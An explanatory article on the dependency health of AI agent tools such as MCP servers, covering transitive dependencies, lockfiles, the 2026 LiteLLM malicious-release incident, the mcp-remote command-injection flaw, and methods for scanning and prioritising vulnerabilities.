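# Dependency health and the security of AI agent tools

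## What agent tools are built from and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using other programs. The model itself only produces text, so it calls agent tools, which are programs or services that do things like read a file, search a database or send an email. Most of these tools are small, and their developers write only part of the code that runs. The rest comes from packages, which are pieces of reusable software that other people publish on public services called package registries. The main registries are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A package that a program needs is called a dependency of that program.

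Dependency health is how safe those packages appear, judged by their known vulnerabilities, how current the installed versions are, and whether anyone still maintains them. Programmers dealt with this long before agents existed, but unhealthy dependencies are more dangerous in agent tools because these tools often start automatically, hold passwords and keys, and act when a model calls them.

### How an agent calls a tool

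Most of what follows concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting models to tools, which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) describe its parts in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. The host is the AI application that uses them, such as the desktop version of Claude, and a component of the host called a client handles the connection to each server. Servers can run on the user's own computer or elsewhere. In July 2026 the protocol's maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). One automated build system can account for a great many downloads, so this figure is not a count of users.

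The client first asks the server for its tools, and the server returns a tool definition for each one: a name, a description in ordinary language, and the parameters it accepts. The host gives these definitions to the model. If a user asks about the weather in New York, the model may pick a tool named `get_weather` and fill in the location. The client sends the tool's name and the arguments to the server, the server runs its code, and the client passes the result back to the model.

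The Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools* (2026), calls this arrangement "model-controlled". It also says that a person "should" be able to refuse a call, but in technical standards that word marks advice that developers may decline, and many do. Majeed and colleagues collected 1,723 applications from the code-sharing site GitHub and used a language model to classify how each one handles tools. They found that 90.8% kept a log of at least part of what happened, but only 37.2% stopped for approval before a tool ran. These are shares of projects, so a few popular applications with good controls could still cover most users.

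An agent skill is simpler. Agent Skills, the site of the open standard, defines it as a folder that contains a file of instructions named `SKILL.md` and may also hold scripts and reference material. At startup, the agent loads only the names and descriptions of its skills. When a task matches a skill, the agent reads the full instructions and may then run the scripts, which can have their own dependencies.

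### How the code arrives

Setting up a local MCP server can take a few lines of configuration. The official Model Context Protocol guide to connecting local servers gives the example of a server that reads and writes files. The user adds an entry to a configuration file with the command `npx`, the option `-y`, the package name `@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem` and the folders that the server may open. After that, launching the application also starts the server.

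`npx` fetches a package from the npm registry, installs it in a cache folder and runs it. `uvx` does the same for Python. The `-y` flag skips the prompt to confirm the installation. Leaving it out would change little, because npm installs without prompting when no terminal is attached, and an application that starts a server in the background normally doesn't attach one. The server then runs with the user's own permissions and can do anything to the user's files that the user could.

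Installing the package in the command also installs the other packages it needs. The packages it lists are its direct dependencies. These dependencies may list further packages, which are called transitive dependencies. The installer continues until every required package is installed.

Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, measured the result for 500 popular projects, 50 from each of ten package ecosystems. The Python projects had on average 4.2 direct and 6.1 transitive dependencies. For JavaScript the averages were 30.9 and 52.8, and for Java projects from the Maven Central registry 5.4 and 74.9. Arafat calls the growth from direct to transitive packages dependency amplification, and defines it for a project *p* as

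α(*p*) = (number of transitive dependencies) / max(number of direct dependencies, 1)

The "max" avoids a division by zero when a project lists no dependencies. Mean amplification was 24.70 for Maven, 4.32 for npm and 1.50 for PyPI. Each figure is the average of the projects' own ratios, so dividing the average counts gives a different number. Arafat stresses how far Maven exceeds npm, which has a reputation for many tiny packages. But the total matters more to a tool's owner than the ratio, and the totals are nearly equal, at 83.7 packages for npm and 80.3 for Maven. The npm ratio is low partly because JavaScript developers list so many packages themselves.

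Neither the JavaScript nor the Python average applies directly to agent tools. The npm counts include packages that only a project's developers need, which `npx` would not normally install for users. The Python sample consists of popular packages such as web frameworks and scientific libraries, and a server built on several of these can have many more dependencies. Starting one Python MCP server installed 77 packages.

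The versions installed depend on what the command and the packages specify. According to Astral, the developer of `uvx`, a bare package name makes the tool take the newest version on the first run and then reuse its cached copy until the user requests a different version or clears or refreshes the cache. Feldroy explains in *Run Any Python CLI Instantly* (2025) that adding `@latest` to the name makes `uvx` take the newest release every time. A new laptop or a container that starts empty has no cached copy, so `uvx` takes the newest version there even without `@latest`.

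A lockfile removes that freedom. It records the exact version of every installed dependency, including transitive ones, so that later installs produce an identical tree even if newer versions have been released, according to npm's *package-lock.json*. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) adds that a secure lockfile must also contain a checksum for each package, a short fingerprint of its contents, so that an altered file fails the comparison.

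A lockfile protects the project it belongs to. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, an analysis by a company that makes AI research tools, points out that it does not protect people who install that project as a package. Their installer chooses versions afresh from the ranges in the package's metadata. The command that launches an agent tool's server installs it this way, so specifying an exact version in the command pins the server but may leave dozens of its dependencies unpinned.

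Majeed and colleagues observe that the server is itself a dependency of the AI application, and no package manager tracks it. In their sample, 85.2% of applications listed their servers in a file, but the file has no common name, so there is no standard place to look up which servers a company's agents use.

### Old flaws and malicious releases

Two different things can go wrong with a dependency. One is that an old flaw stays in place. A programmer makes an honest mistake, someone finds it, and a public record called an advisory lists the package and the affected versions. The maintainers usually publish a repaired version. A tool that keeps the old version remains open to attack, and attackers can now learn from the advisory where to look.

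The other danger is a malicious release, in which an attacker gets hold of a maintainer's account or publishing keys and uploads a new version of a trusted package containing hostile code. PyPI's staff distinguish this from most malware on their registry, which comes as new packages, often with names that resemble well-known ones. People have far less reason to suspect a familiar package. Because the newest version is the harmful one, a tool that never updates is safe from this attack.

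A lockfile keeps out malicious new releases but also keeps old flaws in place, while `@latest` does roughly the reverse. PyPI recommends combining lockfiles with a cooldown, a set delay before new versions may be installed, but warns that security patches should not have to wait.

### The LiteLLM compromise

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious releases of LiteLLM, a Python package that programs use to reach models from many providers. It is normally installed 15 to 20 million times a week. LiteLLM's build system ran a security scanner called Trivy without pinning it to a fixed version, and a compromised copy got in. Dholakia and Jaff, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that the scanner shared an environment with the keys for publishing releases, and that those keys were long-lived. The attackers could use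 them to upload directly to PyPI. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

The payload in version 1.82.7 was hidden in LiteLLM's proxy component and ran when a program loaded that component. Version 1.82.8, released thirteen minutes later, added a file that Python executes every time it starts, even for a program that doesn't use LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code looked for environment variables, SSH keys (which give access to remote machines), cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's own.

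Accounts disagree about how long the attack lasted. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. PyPI, which runs the registry, gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's duration is the most credible, because FutureSearch's own timeline has an engineer downloading the malicious version from PyPI at 11:58, about 33 minutes after the attack ended by FutureSearch's count. PyPI says it received the first report after 1 hour and 19 minutes, which is also 11:58 if counted from the first upload at 10:39.

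PyPI's staff used the download count to estimate that 40 to 50% of installs take whatever version is newest. At the usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, there would have been roughly 258,000 in that time, and the 119,000 downloads are 46% of that number. The estimate assumes that the day was otherwise ordinary.

FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that name LiteLLM as a direct dependency. Of these, 2,054, or 88%, allowed the malicious versions, most often because the developer had set a minimum version and no maximum. Someone still had to install one of these packages during the attack to receive a malicious version through it. However, the count leaves out packages that depend on LiteLLM through another package.

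LiteLLM's notice lists MCP servers and agent frameworks as examples of software that could pull in the bad release without the user asking for LiteLLM. This happened to an engineer at FutureSearch, who describes it in *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, tried to use `uvx` to load one of the company's MCP servers, which was mostly out of use by then. The server depended on LiteLLM without specifying a version.

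According to the log in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), the startup that installed 77 packages downloaded LiteLLM 1.82.8 at 10:58, six minutes after that version appeared. The engineer's own project on the same laptop also used LiteLLM, but its developers had restricted it to versions below 1.77.3, so it was unaffected. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle with fixed dependency versions, were also unaffected.

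The malicious code ran as Python started up, before the model had called any tool, so an approval step before each tool call would not have helped the engineer. The attackers also did not need prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read.

LiteLLM was worth attacking because it handles the keys for all the model providers an organisation uses. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) describes it as the dependency that "sits on every LLM credential in the organization". Prompts pass through the same code, and an agent's prompts can contain private emails, contracts or customer records. The published accounts describe the theft of keys and files and do not mention prompts, but code inside the package could have read those too. Lack of supervision adds to the risk. Nobody at FutureSearch decided to install anything that morning, and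 if an application lets the model call tools without approval, a compromised tool can keep acting while appearing to do ordinary work.

### The three parts of dependency health, and a calendar server

Dependency health has three parts: known vulnerabilities, version currency, and maintenance. A dependency has a known vulnerability if an advisory covers the installed version. Version currency is measured by technical lag, which is how far the installed version is behind the newest one, in time or in releases. Maintenance is whether anyone would still fix a problem in the package, and a package that no one would fix is abandoned.

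At 10:58 on the day of the attack, LiteLLM 1.82.8 would have done well on all three parts, because it had no advisory, it was the newest version, and an active company backed the project. The three parts measure the ordinary ageing of software, and they can't reveal a stolen publishing key until somebody notices the problem.

To compare the ways of judging health, suppose that an MCP server lets an agent read and change its owner's calendar, and that three of the server's packages are in the following state.

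| Package | Installed version | Newest version | What else is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1.0, released 25 months ago | 2.6.0, released one month ago | An advisory covers 2.0.0 up to but not including 2.3.0. The flaw is in a function that the server never calls. |
| B | The newest, released five years ago | Same | No commits (recorded changes to the code) since then, and no advisory. |
| C | The newest, released six hours ago | Same | Nothing yet. |

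A server can easily end up with such a mixture. If its developer fixed the version of A but left the version of C open, the next fresh start would produce it.

Package A is listed as vulnerable because version 2.1.0 falls within the advisory's range, and upgrading to 2.3.0 or later would remove the flaw. The flaw may not matter to a server that never calls the affected function. Package B has no lag because no newer version exists. Its five years without a release could mean that the package is small and finished, or that nobody is left to respond to a report.

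Package C looks the healthiest of the three, but the least is known about it. It has been public for longer than the malicious LiteLLM releases were, though that is little reassurance. Those releases were discovered quickly partly because a bug made the malware keep starting new copies of itself until the FutureSearch engineer's laptop had 11,000 processes and froze. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for much longer than six hours.

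## Find known vulnerabilities and patch them

The most common way to keep dependencies healthy is to find packages with published vulnerabilities and install patched versions. OWASP, a non-profit known for its list of the ten main security risks for web applications, has warned about outdated and vulnerable components since 2013, according to Rosso, Jaffar and colleagues (2025) in *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners*.

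The case for patching known vulnerabilities is strong. An advisory describes a specific defect, usually one that somebody has reproduced, and identifies the affected versions. That is much stronger evidence of a security problem than a package's age or an inactive maintainer. The advisory also usually names the version that fixes the flaw, so a tool's owner knows which one to install. Once one researcher has found a flaw, a program can check everyone else's packages against the advisory in seconds. Attackers read the same advisories, so a tool that keeps an affected version is exposed to people who could never have found the flaw themselves.

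Few people dispute that this should be the minimum. They disagree about how much it misses and how much needless work it creates.

### How a scan works

Programmers call this kind of scan software composition analysis. The scanner needs the name and exact version of every package, which it can get from a lockfile or a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components. The two main SBOM formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. A manifest, the file in which developers declare what their project needs, is a poor substitute. *What Is Under the Hood?* (2026) explains that a manifest may list only the direct dependencies and give only a range of versions.

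Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, studied 2,414 open-source projects in four programming languages and found that SBOM generators gave accurate and consistent results when they worked from lockfiles. They blame much of the inconsistency in earlier studies on the use of manifests. However, they also used the lockfiles to determine the correct answers, so the experiment shows that the generators read lockfiles well, but not that a lockfile matches what runs on a user's computer. For agent tools, the two often differ because `npx` and `uvx` choose the versions of many dependencies at installation. A safer method is to install the server in an isolated folder and list the installed packages.

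Next, the scanner checks the list against advisory databases. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) has given publicly known vulnerabilities standard identifiers since 1999. The US standards agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds product names and severity ratings to CVE records. The GitHub Advisory Database describes flaws in packages from npm, PyPI and other registries, and gives them identifiers that begin with GHSA. Google's Open Source Vulnerabilities database (OSV) gathers advisories from GitHub and elsewhere in one format.

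The tool in *KEVGraph* (2026), for example, reads the lockfile, sends OSV a batch of queries and receives short records of the matches. It then fetches each full record to get the flaw's CVE identifier. One flaw can have several identifiers, so without this step it could be counted more than once.

The matching itself is a comparison of version numbers. In the simplest advisory, an installed version *v* is affected if

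*introduced* ≤ *v* < *fixed*

where *introduced* is the first version with the flaw and *fixed* is the first version without it.

The scanner then attaches a severity rating, usually a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, 9.0 or more is critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and 4.0 to 6.9 is medium. The score reflects how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage would follow, but not how likely an attack is.

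Finally, the owner chooses a version outside the affected range. The lowest such version usually brings the fewest other changes. If the flawed package is a transitive dependency, the package that brings it in must also accept the new version. If it doesn't, the owner has to wait for its maintainers to allow it, or force the newer version and test the result. It makes sense to scan again after the update, because the new version may have different dependencies.

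The calendar server uses version 2.1.0 of package A. The vulnerable range runs from 2.0.0 up to, but not including, 2.3.0, so the scanner reports a match, and 2.3.0 is the smallest upgrade that leaves the range. The server never calls the flawed function, but a scanner that compares only versions can't detect that. The scanner reports nothing for packages B and C.

### The mcp-remote flaw

A 2025 case involving the npm package mcp-remote shows the process working well. Many AI applications could at first connect only to MCP servers on the same computer, and mcp-remote let them use remote servers by relaying messages. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* reports more than 437,000 downloads of the package.

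When a remote server requires a login, it sends the address of the login page. A malicious server could send mcp-remote a crafted address that made the user's computer run a command. *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), from JFrog, the security company whose researcher found the flaw, gives the harmless example `file:/c:/windows/system32/calc.exe`, which opens the Windows calculator.

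GCVE's *GHSA-6XPM-GGF7-WC3P* (2025), which reproduces GitHub's advisory, reports that the flaw in the npm package `mcp-remote` was introduced in version 0.0.5 and fixed in 0.1.16. An owner whose configuration pins version 0.1.15 is affected and can solve the problem by changing the pin to 0.1.16. JFrog's advisory offers no other remedy, though in a press statement JFrog also recommended avoiding untrusted servers and using encrypted connections.

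GitHub rates the flaw as critical, and JFrog scores it 9.6. The advisory records the reasons for the score in a line of abbreviations called a vector. An attacker can exploit the flaw over a network (AV:N) without special conditions (AC:L) or an account (PR:N), but a user has to do something, such as connect to the server (UI:R). The damage can spread beyond the flawed program (S:C), and the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability is high (C:H, I:H, A:H).

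CVSS 3.1 turns each of these ratings into a number. High harm counts as 0.56, so the combined harm is

1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.9148

Because the damage can spread beyond the program, the impact is

7.52 × (0.9148 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.9148 − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 6.048

The ease of attack is

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.835

where the last four factors stand for network access, low complexity, no account and the need for a user's action. The score is then 1.08 × (6.048 + 2.835) ≈ 9.594, which the standard rounds up to 9.6. If the attack had needed no action by the user, the last factor would have been 0.85 and the score would have reached the maximum of 10.

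None of these numbers depends on how a particular owner uses the package. Someone who connects only to their own company's server over an encrypted connection sees the same 9.6 in the report as someone who tries out servers from strangers. The score does change with the version of CVSS. OSV's *GHSA-p6rm-483j-37jf* (2025) rates a command injection flaw in mcp-cli, another MCP program, at 5.6 (medium) under version 3 and 2.9 (low) under version 4. A company that patches everything rated medium or above would patch this flaw if it used version 3 but not if it used version 4.

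### Why scanners disagree

Scanners can give quite different results for the same software. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026) compared three of them on images from Docker Hub, a public collection of ready-made software bundles. Grype reported 59.1 million findings, Trivy 45.0 million and OSV-Scanner 38.0 million.

Part of this gap comes from failed scans. Trivy finished without an error on only 79.9% of images, compared with 96.4% for Grype. Trivy's failures were mostly caused by several copies running at once and competing for the same cache. If the failed images resembled the others, complete runs would have given about 56 million findings for Trivy and 61 million for Grype, shrinking the difference from 24% to 8%. Failures can't explain the low count for OSV-Scanner, which ran without error on at least 94.6% of images.

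Names cause much of the remaining disagreement. The NVD identifies products by Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) names, which contain a vendor, a product and a version. People choose the official vendor and product names by hand. Newer tools tend to use the package URL, or purl, which a program can build from the registry and the package name. For example, the purl for version 0.1.15 of mcp-remote is `pkg:npm/mcp-remote@0.1.15`.

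The records for mcp-remote show how a match can fail. GitHub's advisory lists the npm package. OSV's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025), a record of the same flaw that OSV converted from the CVE entry, instead lists a code repository under the account `punkpeye`. Both records link to the same fix, which is in a repository under the account `geelen`. A scanner that searches for the npm package will find the flaw through GitHub's advisory, but could miss it if it had only the converted record. That record still had the `punkpeye` address when OSV last modified it in October 2026.

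Rosso and colleagues tested how seven scanners handle such difficulties. They wrote 16 small SBOMs, each with a known correct result. For example, one contained a single component with a known vulnerability, and a scanner passed if its output included the right CVE identifier. They recorded a silent failure when a scanner gave neither the right result nor a warning that identified the problem. The table counts their published results, and its passes include tests that Grype and dep-scan passed after the researchers filled in an optional version field.

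| Scanner | Expected result | Useful warning | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency-Track | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Grype | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| dep-scan | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| Bomber | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| FOSSA | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Vulert | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Snyk | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The researchers picked awkward cases, so these results aren't error rates for ordinary use. They did not intend to rank the tools, and they reported the problems to the developers, some of whom then released improvements. Six of the 16 tests required support for CPE, which matters less for packages from npm and PyPI. All seven scanners found the flaw in the basic purl test, again with the version field filled in for Grype and dep-scan.

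The silent failures are still worrying. When that field was empty, Grype and dep-scan ignored the version inside the purl and reported nothing. FOSSA's web interface showed components that FOSSA had not checked for vulnerabilities. An owner could see a complete list of packages with no warnings and not realise that the scanner had skipped some of them.

Version ranges are another source of error. Database maintainers sometimes get wrong which releases contain a flaw. A scanner can also misread a correct range, because registries don't all order versions by the same rule. For example, version 0.1.9 of mcp-remote is older than 0.1.16 and has the flaw, but a program that compares the two as text, character by character, puts 0.1.9 last and treats it as repaired.

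Matching can't detect copied code at all. If the calendar server's developer had pasted the flawed function from package A into their own file, the flaw would be there without a package name or version to match. A purl can't describe such code because it covers only software installed through a package manager.

Scanners also miss transitive dependencies. *KEVGraph* reads complete dependency trees for npm and PyPI but only the direct dependencies of Maven projects, because Maven has no standard lockfile. Such a scan would miss about 93% of a Maven project's packages, based on Arafat's averages.

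Dependencies are even harder to find in agent skills, because they may appear only in a sentence of instructions. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested five ordinary SBOM generators on 500 skills whose dependencies two researchers had marked. The best overall, Microsoft's, found 56% of the packages, and 40% of what it listed was wrong. A tool they built for skills found 97%, with 11% wrong. They then ran this tool on 1.43 million public skills. More than a third depended on a package, another skill or an outside service, but only 1.40% had a field that could declare this.

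Jia and colleagues also looked for skills that led to MCP services, including mcp-remote, with reported vulnerabilities or malicious code. They found 29, but 27 of these reached the service only through another skill, so someone who read the skill's own instructions would not have seen the service.

### What it means when a scan finds nothing

A scanner can report only flaws that someone has already found and published. An empty result is therefore some reassurance about a package that many experts have examined, but almost none about a package that nobody has examined. Rosso and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that an empty result supports no statement about whether a product is secure.

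A simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose a package contains a serious flaw with probability *p*, and that if it does, someone would have found and published the flaw by now with probability *d*. If no advisory exists, the probability of a flaw is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If a package starts with a 50% chance of having a flaw and is popular enough that *d* is 90%, the absence of an advisory lowers that chance to about 9%. If hardly anyone uses it and *d* is 5%, the chance falls only to 49%. These inputs are invented, but the pattern holds for any starting value. Package B's five-year clean record would be strong evidence if thousands of companies relied on it, but very weak evidence if only a few hobbyists did. Package C has been public for six hours, so its clean record means almost nothing yet.

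Most MCP servers resemble the little-used package. In 2025, the security company Endor Labs studied 10,663 code repositories with MCP servers. According to a summary by Resilient Cyber, 66% had fewer than ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), and 75% belonged to individuals.

Published vulnerabilities in the servers themselves are correspondingly rare. A search of the NVD for "MCP" in February 2026 returned 116 entries, of which 35 concerned open-source MCP servers, according to *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026). The official public registry had 21,643 servers by August, according to Kraishan's *Same Name, Different Server* (2026). Even if each of the 35 entries concerned a different server in the registry, that would be only about one server in 600. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that most published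 vulnerabilities are severe, which could mean that researchers report the striking flaws and leave the rest unreported.

Kraishan's scan of source code suggests that many more weaknesses exist. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimated that roughly 7.6% of servers have a high-severity weakness. Most of these servers accept network connections without checking who is calling, and Kraishan did not confirm that anyone could exploit them. Not all of these weaknesses would deserve an advisory, but 7.6% is about one in 13, far more than one in 600.

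Scanning for unpublished flaws is much less reliable than checking dependencies against published advisories. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, report that existing MCP security scanners marked 96.89% of servers as risky. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct, and the scanners often gave conflicting results. An owner who switched to these tools would get far more warnings without knowing which were correct.

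### How many MCP servers have vulnerable dependencies

The large academic studies of MCP servers have not checked whether the servers' dependencies have known vulnerabilities. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) examined 8,060 servers and found that they rely heavily on the same few packages. Java servers overwhelmingly use the Spring framework, for example, so one flaw in Spring could affect most of them. But the study did not match package versions against advisories. Kraishan checked whether servers pin their dependencies, which doesn't show whether the pinned versions are vulnerable. Majeed and colleagues also point out that MCP servers have no vulnerability database of their own where owners could look up known flaws.

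The available counts come from security companies, which benefit when the problem looks serious. The clearest is in Bindfort's *The MCP package looked clean. The installed tree did not*. The company checked 31 MCP server packages, 21 from npm and 10 from PyPI, in two ways. Looking up only each server's own package produced one finding. Installing each package and scanning everything that came with it produced 69, of which 36 were high or critical. Eleven of the 31 servers (35%) had at least one.

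Bindfort does not say whether it chose the packages at random. Even if it did, the sample is so small that the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 21% and 53%. Bindfort also keeps the packages' names private while it contacts maintainers, so outsiders can't repeat the test. The comparison between the two checks is more useful than the percentage because both checks covered the same packages. Almost all the known flaws were in dependencies, where a search for the server's name would not find them.

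Straiker tracks 17,651 servers and reports at least one known vulnerability in 4,242 of them, or 24%, but does not specify whether the flaws are in the servers' own code or in their dependencies. Stocks's *What You're Installing When You Add an MCP Server* describes an index of over 6,000 servers compiled by the company mistaike.ai. One of them, a framework for coordinating several agents, had 103 known vulnerabilities in its dependencies, four of them critical. Stocks considers the framework well maintained and attributes the vulnerabilities to the many AI packages it brings in. The article gives examples from the top of the list but not the overall share of servers affected.

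Securin scanned 2,518 repositories and counted 4,381 vulnerabilities in packages, of which only 100 were high-severity. Its report calls for caution, partly because it lists a flaw in the package brace-expansion as affecting 1,101 servers, or 26.33%, when 1,101 is 44% of 2,518. Some of its most common findings also have little to do with the code of MCP servers. For example, Securin found a flaw from 2010 in the GNU C Library, a basic part of Linux, in 868 servers. Including the operating system in a scan can change the count far more than the quality of the servers does.

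Known vulnerabilities in dependencies seem to be common among MCP servers, perhaps affecting a quarter to a third of them. Nobody has yet measured the share on a large sample with a published method, and the existing counts don't show how many of the flaws an attacker could exploit.

### The volume of new vulnerabilities

A scan goes out of date even when the software stays the same, because people keep publishing new advisories. The CVE programme published about 40,000 records in 2024, or roughly 109 a day. Attackers exploit only a small share of these vulnerabilities.

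Most of these flaws are in software that a given agent tool doesn't contain. But a typical dependency tree has dozens of packages, so the owner can expect new matches regularly, and each one takes time to read about, patch and test. Someone who scans a server only before installing it will soon be relying on an outdated result.

Fixes can also take time. People who find a flaw normally keep it private until the maintainers have had time to repair it. Until then, scanners have no advisory to match and users have no safe version to install.

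The databases have also had trouble with volume. In February 2024 NIST announced delays in analyzing new NVD entries, and a large backlog built up. A scanner that depends on the NVD's product names can't match an entry until someone adds them. Owners of agent tools can avoid some of this delay by using GitHub's advisories or OSV, which match packages by their registry names. For mcp-remote, GitHub published its advisory less than three hours after the CVE record appeared on 9 July 2025. Snyk's entry, *Command Injection Affecting mcp-remote package* (2025), is dated five days later.

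## Patch only what can be exploited

Critics of blanket patching accept that most of a scanner's matches are correct, but argue that a flaw matters only if an attacker can use it against the program being scanned. They think owners should fix exploitable flaws quickly and the rest when convenient.

Patching only exploitable flaws is attractive because so many new ones are being found. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, says researchers found most of the new ones with the help of AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, according to VulnCheck figures in KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Someone who patched everything would therefore apply about 70 patches for each one that blocked a known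 attack. Developers already skip much of this work, and *DEPTEX* (2026) cites research in which they accepted only about 32% of the changes that automated tools proposed.

The 1.4% figure is less comforting than it looks. A constant share of a doubled total means that attackers are exploiting about twice as many flaws, roughly 1,400 instead of 700. More organisations can now issue CVE identifiers, which raises the number of published flaws without any change in attackers' behaviour. For this reason, Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of attacks, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones. The 1.4% figure also can include only attacks that somebody noticed. Security companies watch for attacks on popular business software, but probably not for attacks on a calendar server on one person's laptop.

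### The catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities

The simplest way to set priorities is to check whether attackers have already used a flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public list of such flaws, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw must have a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, such as an update, to be listed. Failed attacks count as exploitation, including those on honeypots (decoy computers set up to attract attackers), but a published demonstration of an exploit does not.

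In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws rapidly and defer lower-risk ones. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, lists the four questions that determine the deadline:

- Can people outside the agency reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw in KEV?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

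Deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, and the least urgent flaws can wait for the next major upgrade.

Node2Shell, a flaw in Node.js, is an example of what this approach puts first. Node.js runs JavaScript outside a browser, so every server started with `npx` depends on it. Claessens (2026) reports in *Node2Shell* that attackers were exploiting the flaw in October 2026, after the Node.js developers had fixed it, and that CISA urged users to update without delay. An npm lockfile does not normally list Node.js, so an owner who scanned only the lockfile could spend the day on minor package alerts and miss this flaw.

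The lack of a KEV listing is only weak evidence that a flaw is safe, although a listing is strong evidence of danger. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on VulnCheck's decoy copies of a medical records program. Attackers exploited eight flaws, starting on five of them within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE identifiers. On 4 December 2026, none of the eight was in CISA's catalogue, although all were in VulnCheck's free one. CISA can also list flaws very late. ComplianceHub notes that in August 2026 it added two flaws from 2015.

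### Forecasts of exploitation

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an association of security response teams, publishes a score between 0 and 1 for each CVE. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) explains that a machine learning model calculates each score daily from information such as the flaw's age, the words in its description, mentions online and any published exploit code. FIRST does not release the underlying data or the model, so outsiders can't check how it arrived at a particular score.

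To use EPSS, an owner picks a threshold and patches every flaw above it. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) describes two measures of how well this works:

coverage = (exploited flaws above the threshold) / (all exploited flaws)

efficiency = (exploited flaws above the threshold) / (all flaws above the threshold)

Suppose attackers exploit 140 of 10,000 flaws. If 500 flaws are above the threshold and attackers exploit 70 of them, coverage is 50% (70 of 140) and efficiency is 14% (70 of 500). Patching 500 flaws at random would have an efficiency of about 1.4%. Lowering the threshold usually raises coverage and reduces efficiency, so the choice of threshold depends on how much patching the owner can do.

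*Vulnerability Management Chaining* reports that EPSS does better than CVSS severity scores on both measures. EPSS still misses many exploited vulnerabilities: *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) cites a true-positive rate (coverage) of 48.89% at a threshold of 0.088. The same paper describes a comparison by Koscinski and colleagues, who ranked 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities with four systems, including EPSS and CVSS, and found that only five vulnerabilities appeared in the top 100 of every list.

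The 30-day window matters to anyone who plans to postpone a fix for longer. If a flaw has a 2% chance of exploitation in each 30-day period, the chance over twelve periods is

1 − (1 − 0.02)¹² ≈ 21.5%

This is only an illustration, since real scores rise and fall, but a low score today is a poor reason to ignore a flaw for a year. The score also covers attacks anywhere in the world, so it is the same whether an owner's program never runs the flawed code or runs it on every request.

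### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis checks whether a particular program can execute the flawed code. The analyser starts from the program's entry points, which are the functions that outside requests can trigger. In an MCP server, these include the function behind each tool. The analyser then reads the code of the program and its dependencies to build a call graph, which has an arrow from each function to every function it calls. If a chain of arrows leads from an entry point to the flawed function, the flaw is reachable.

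Suppose the calendar server has a tool called `create_event`, which calls a function that reads dates, and that function calls a time-zone function in package A. If the flaw is in package A's template function and no chain of calls leads there, the analyser marks the flaw as unreachable.

This method only works if somebody has recorded which function contains the flaw. Zhou and colleagues found that most advisories give only the package and its versions. Go's vulnerability database does name the functions, so they tested the method on 12 popular Go projects. Their analysis kept 31 of 121 reported vulnerabilities, a cut of 74.4%. *SCARVA* (2026) reports that VulTracer removes 94% of the false positives from npm's built-in scanner. *Software Supply Chain Smells* (2026) cites a study by Mir and colleagues in which fewer than 1% of Maven packages had a path to vulnerable code.

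These figures measure how much work a filter removes, so one that deleted every alert would score 100%. An owner also needs to know how many alerts about real flaws the filter deletes.

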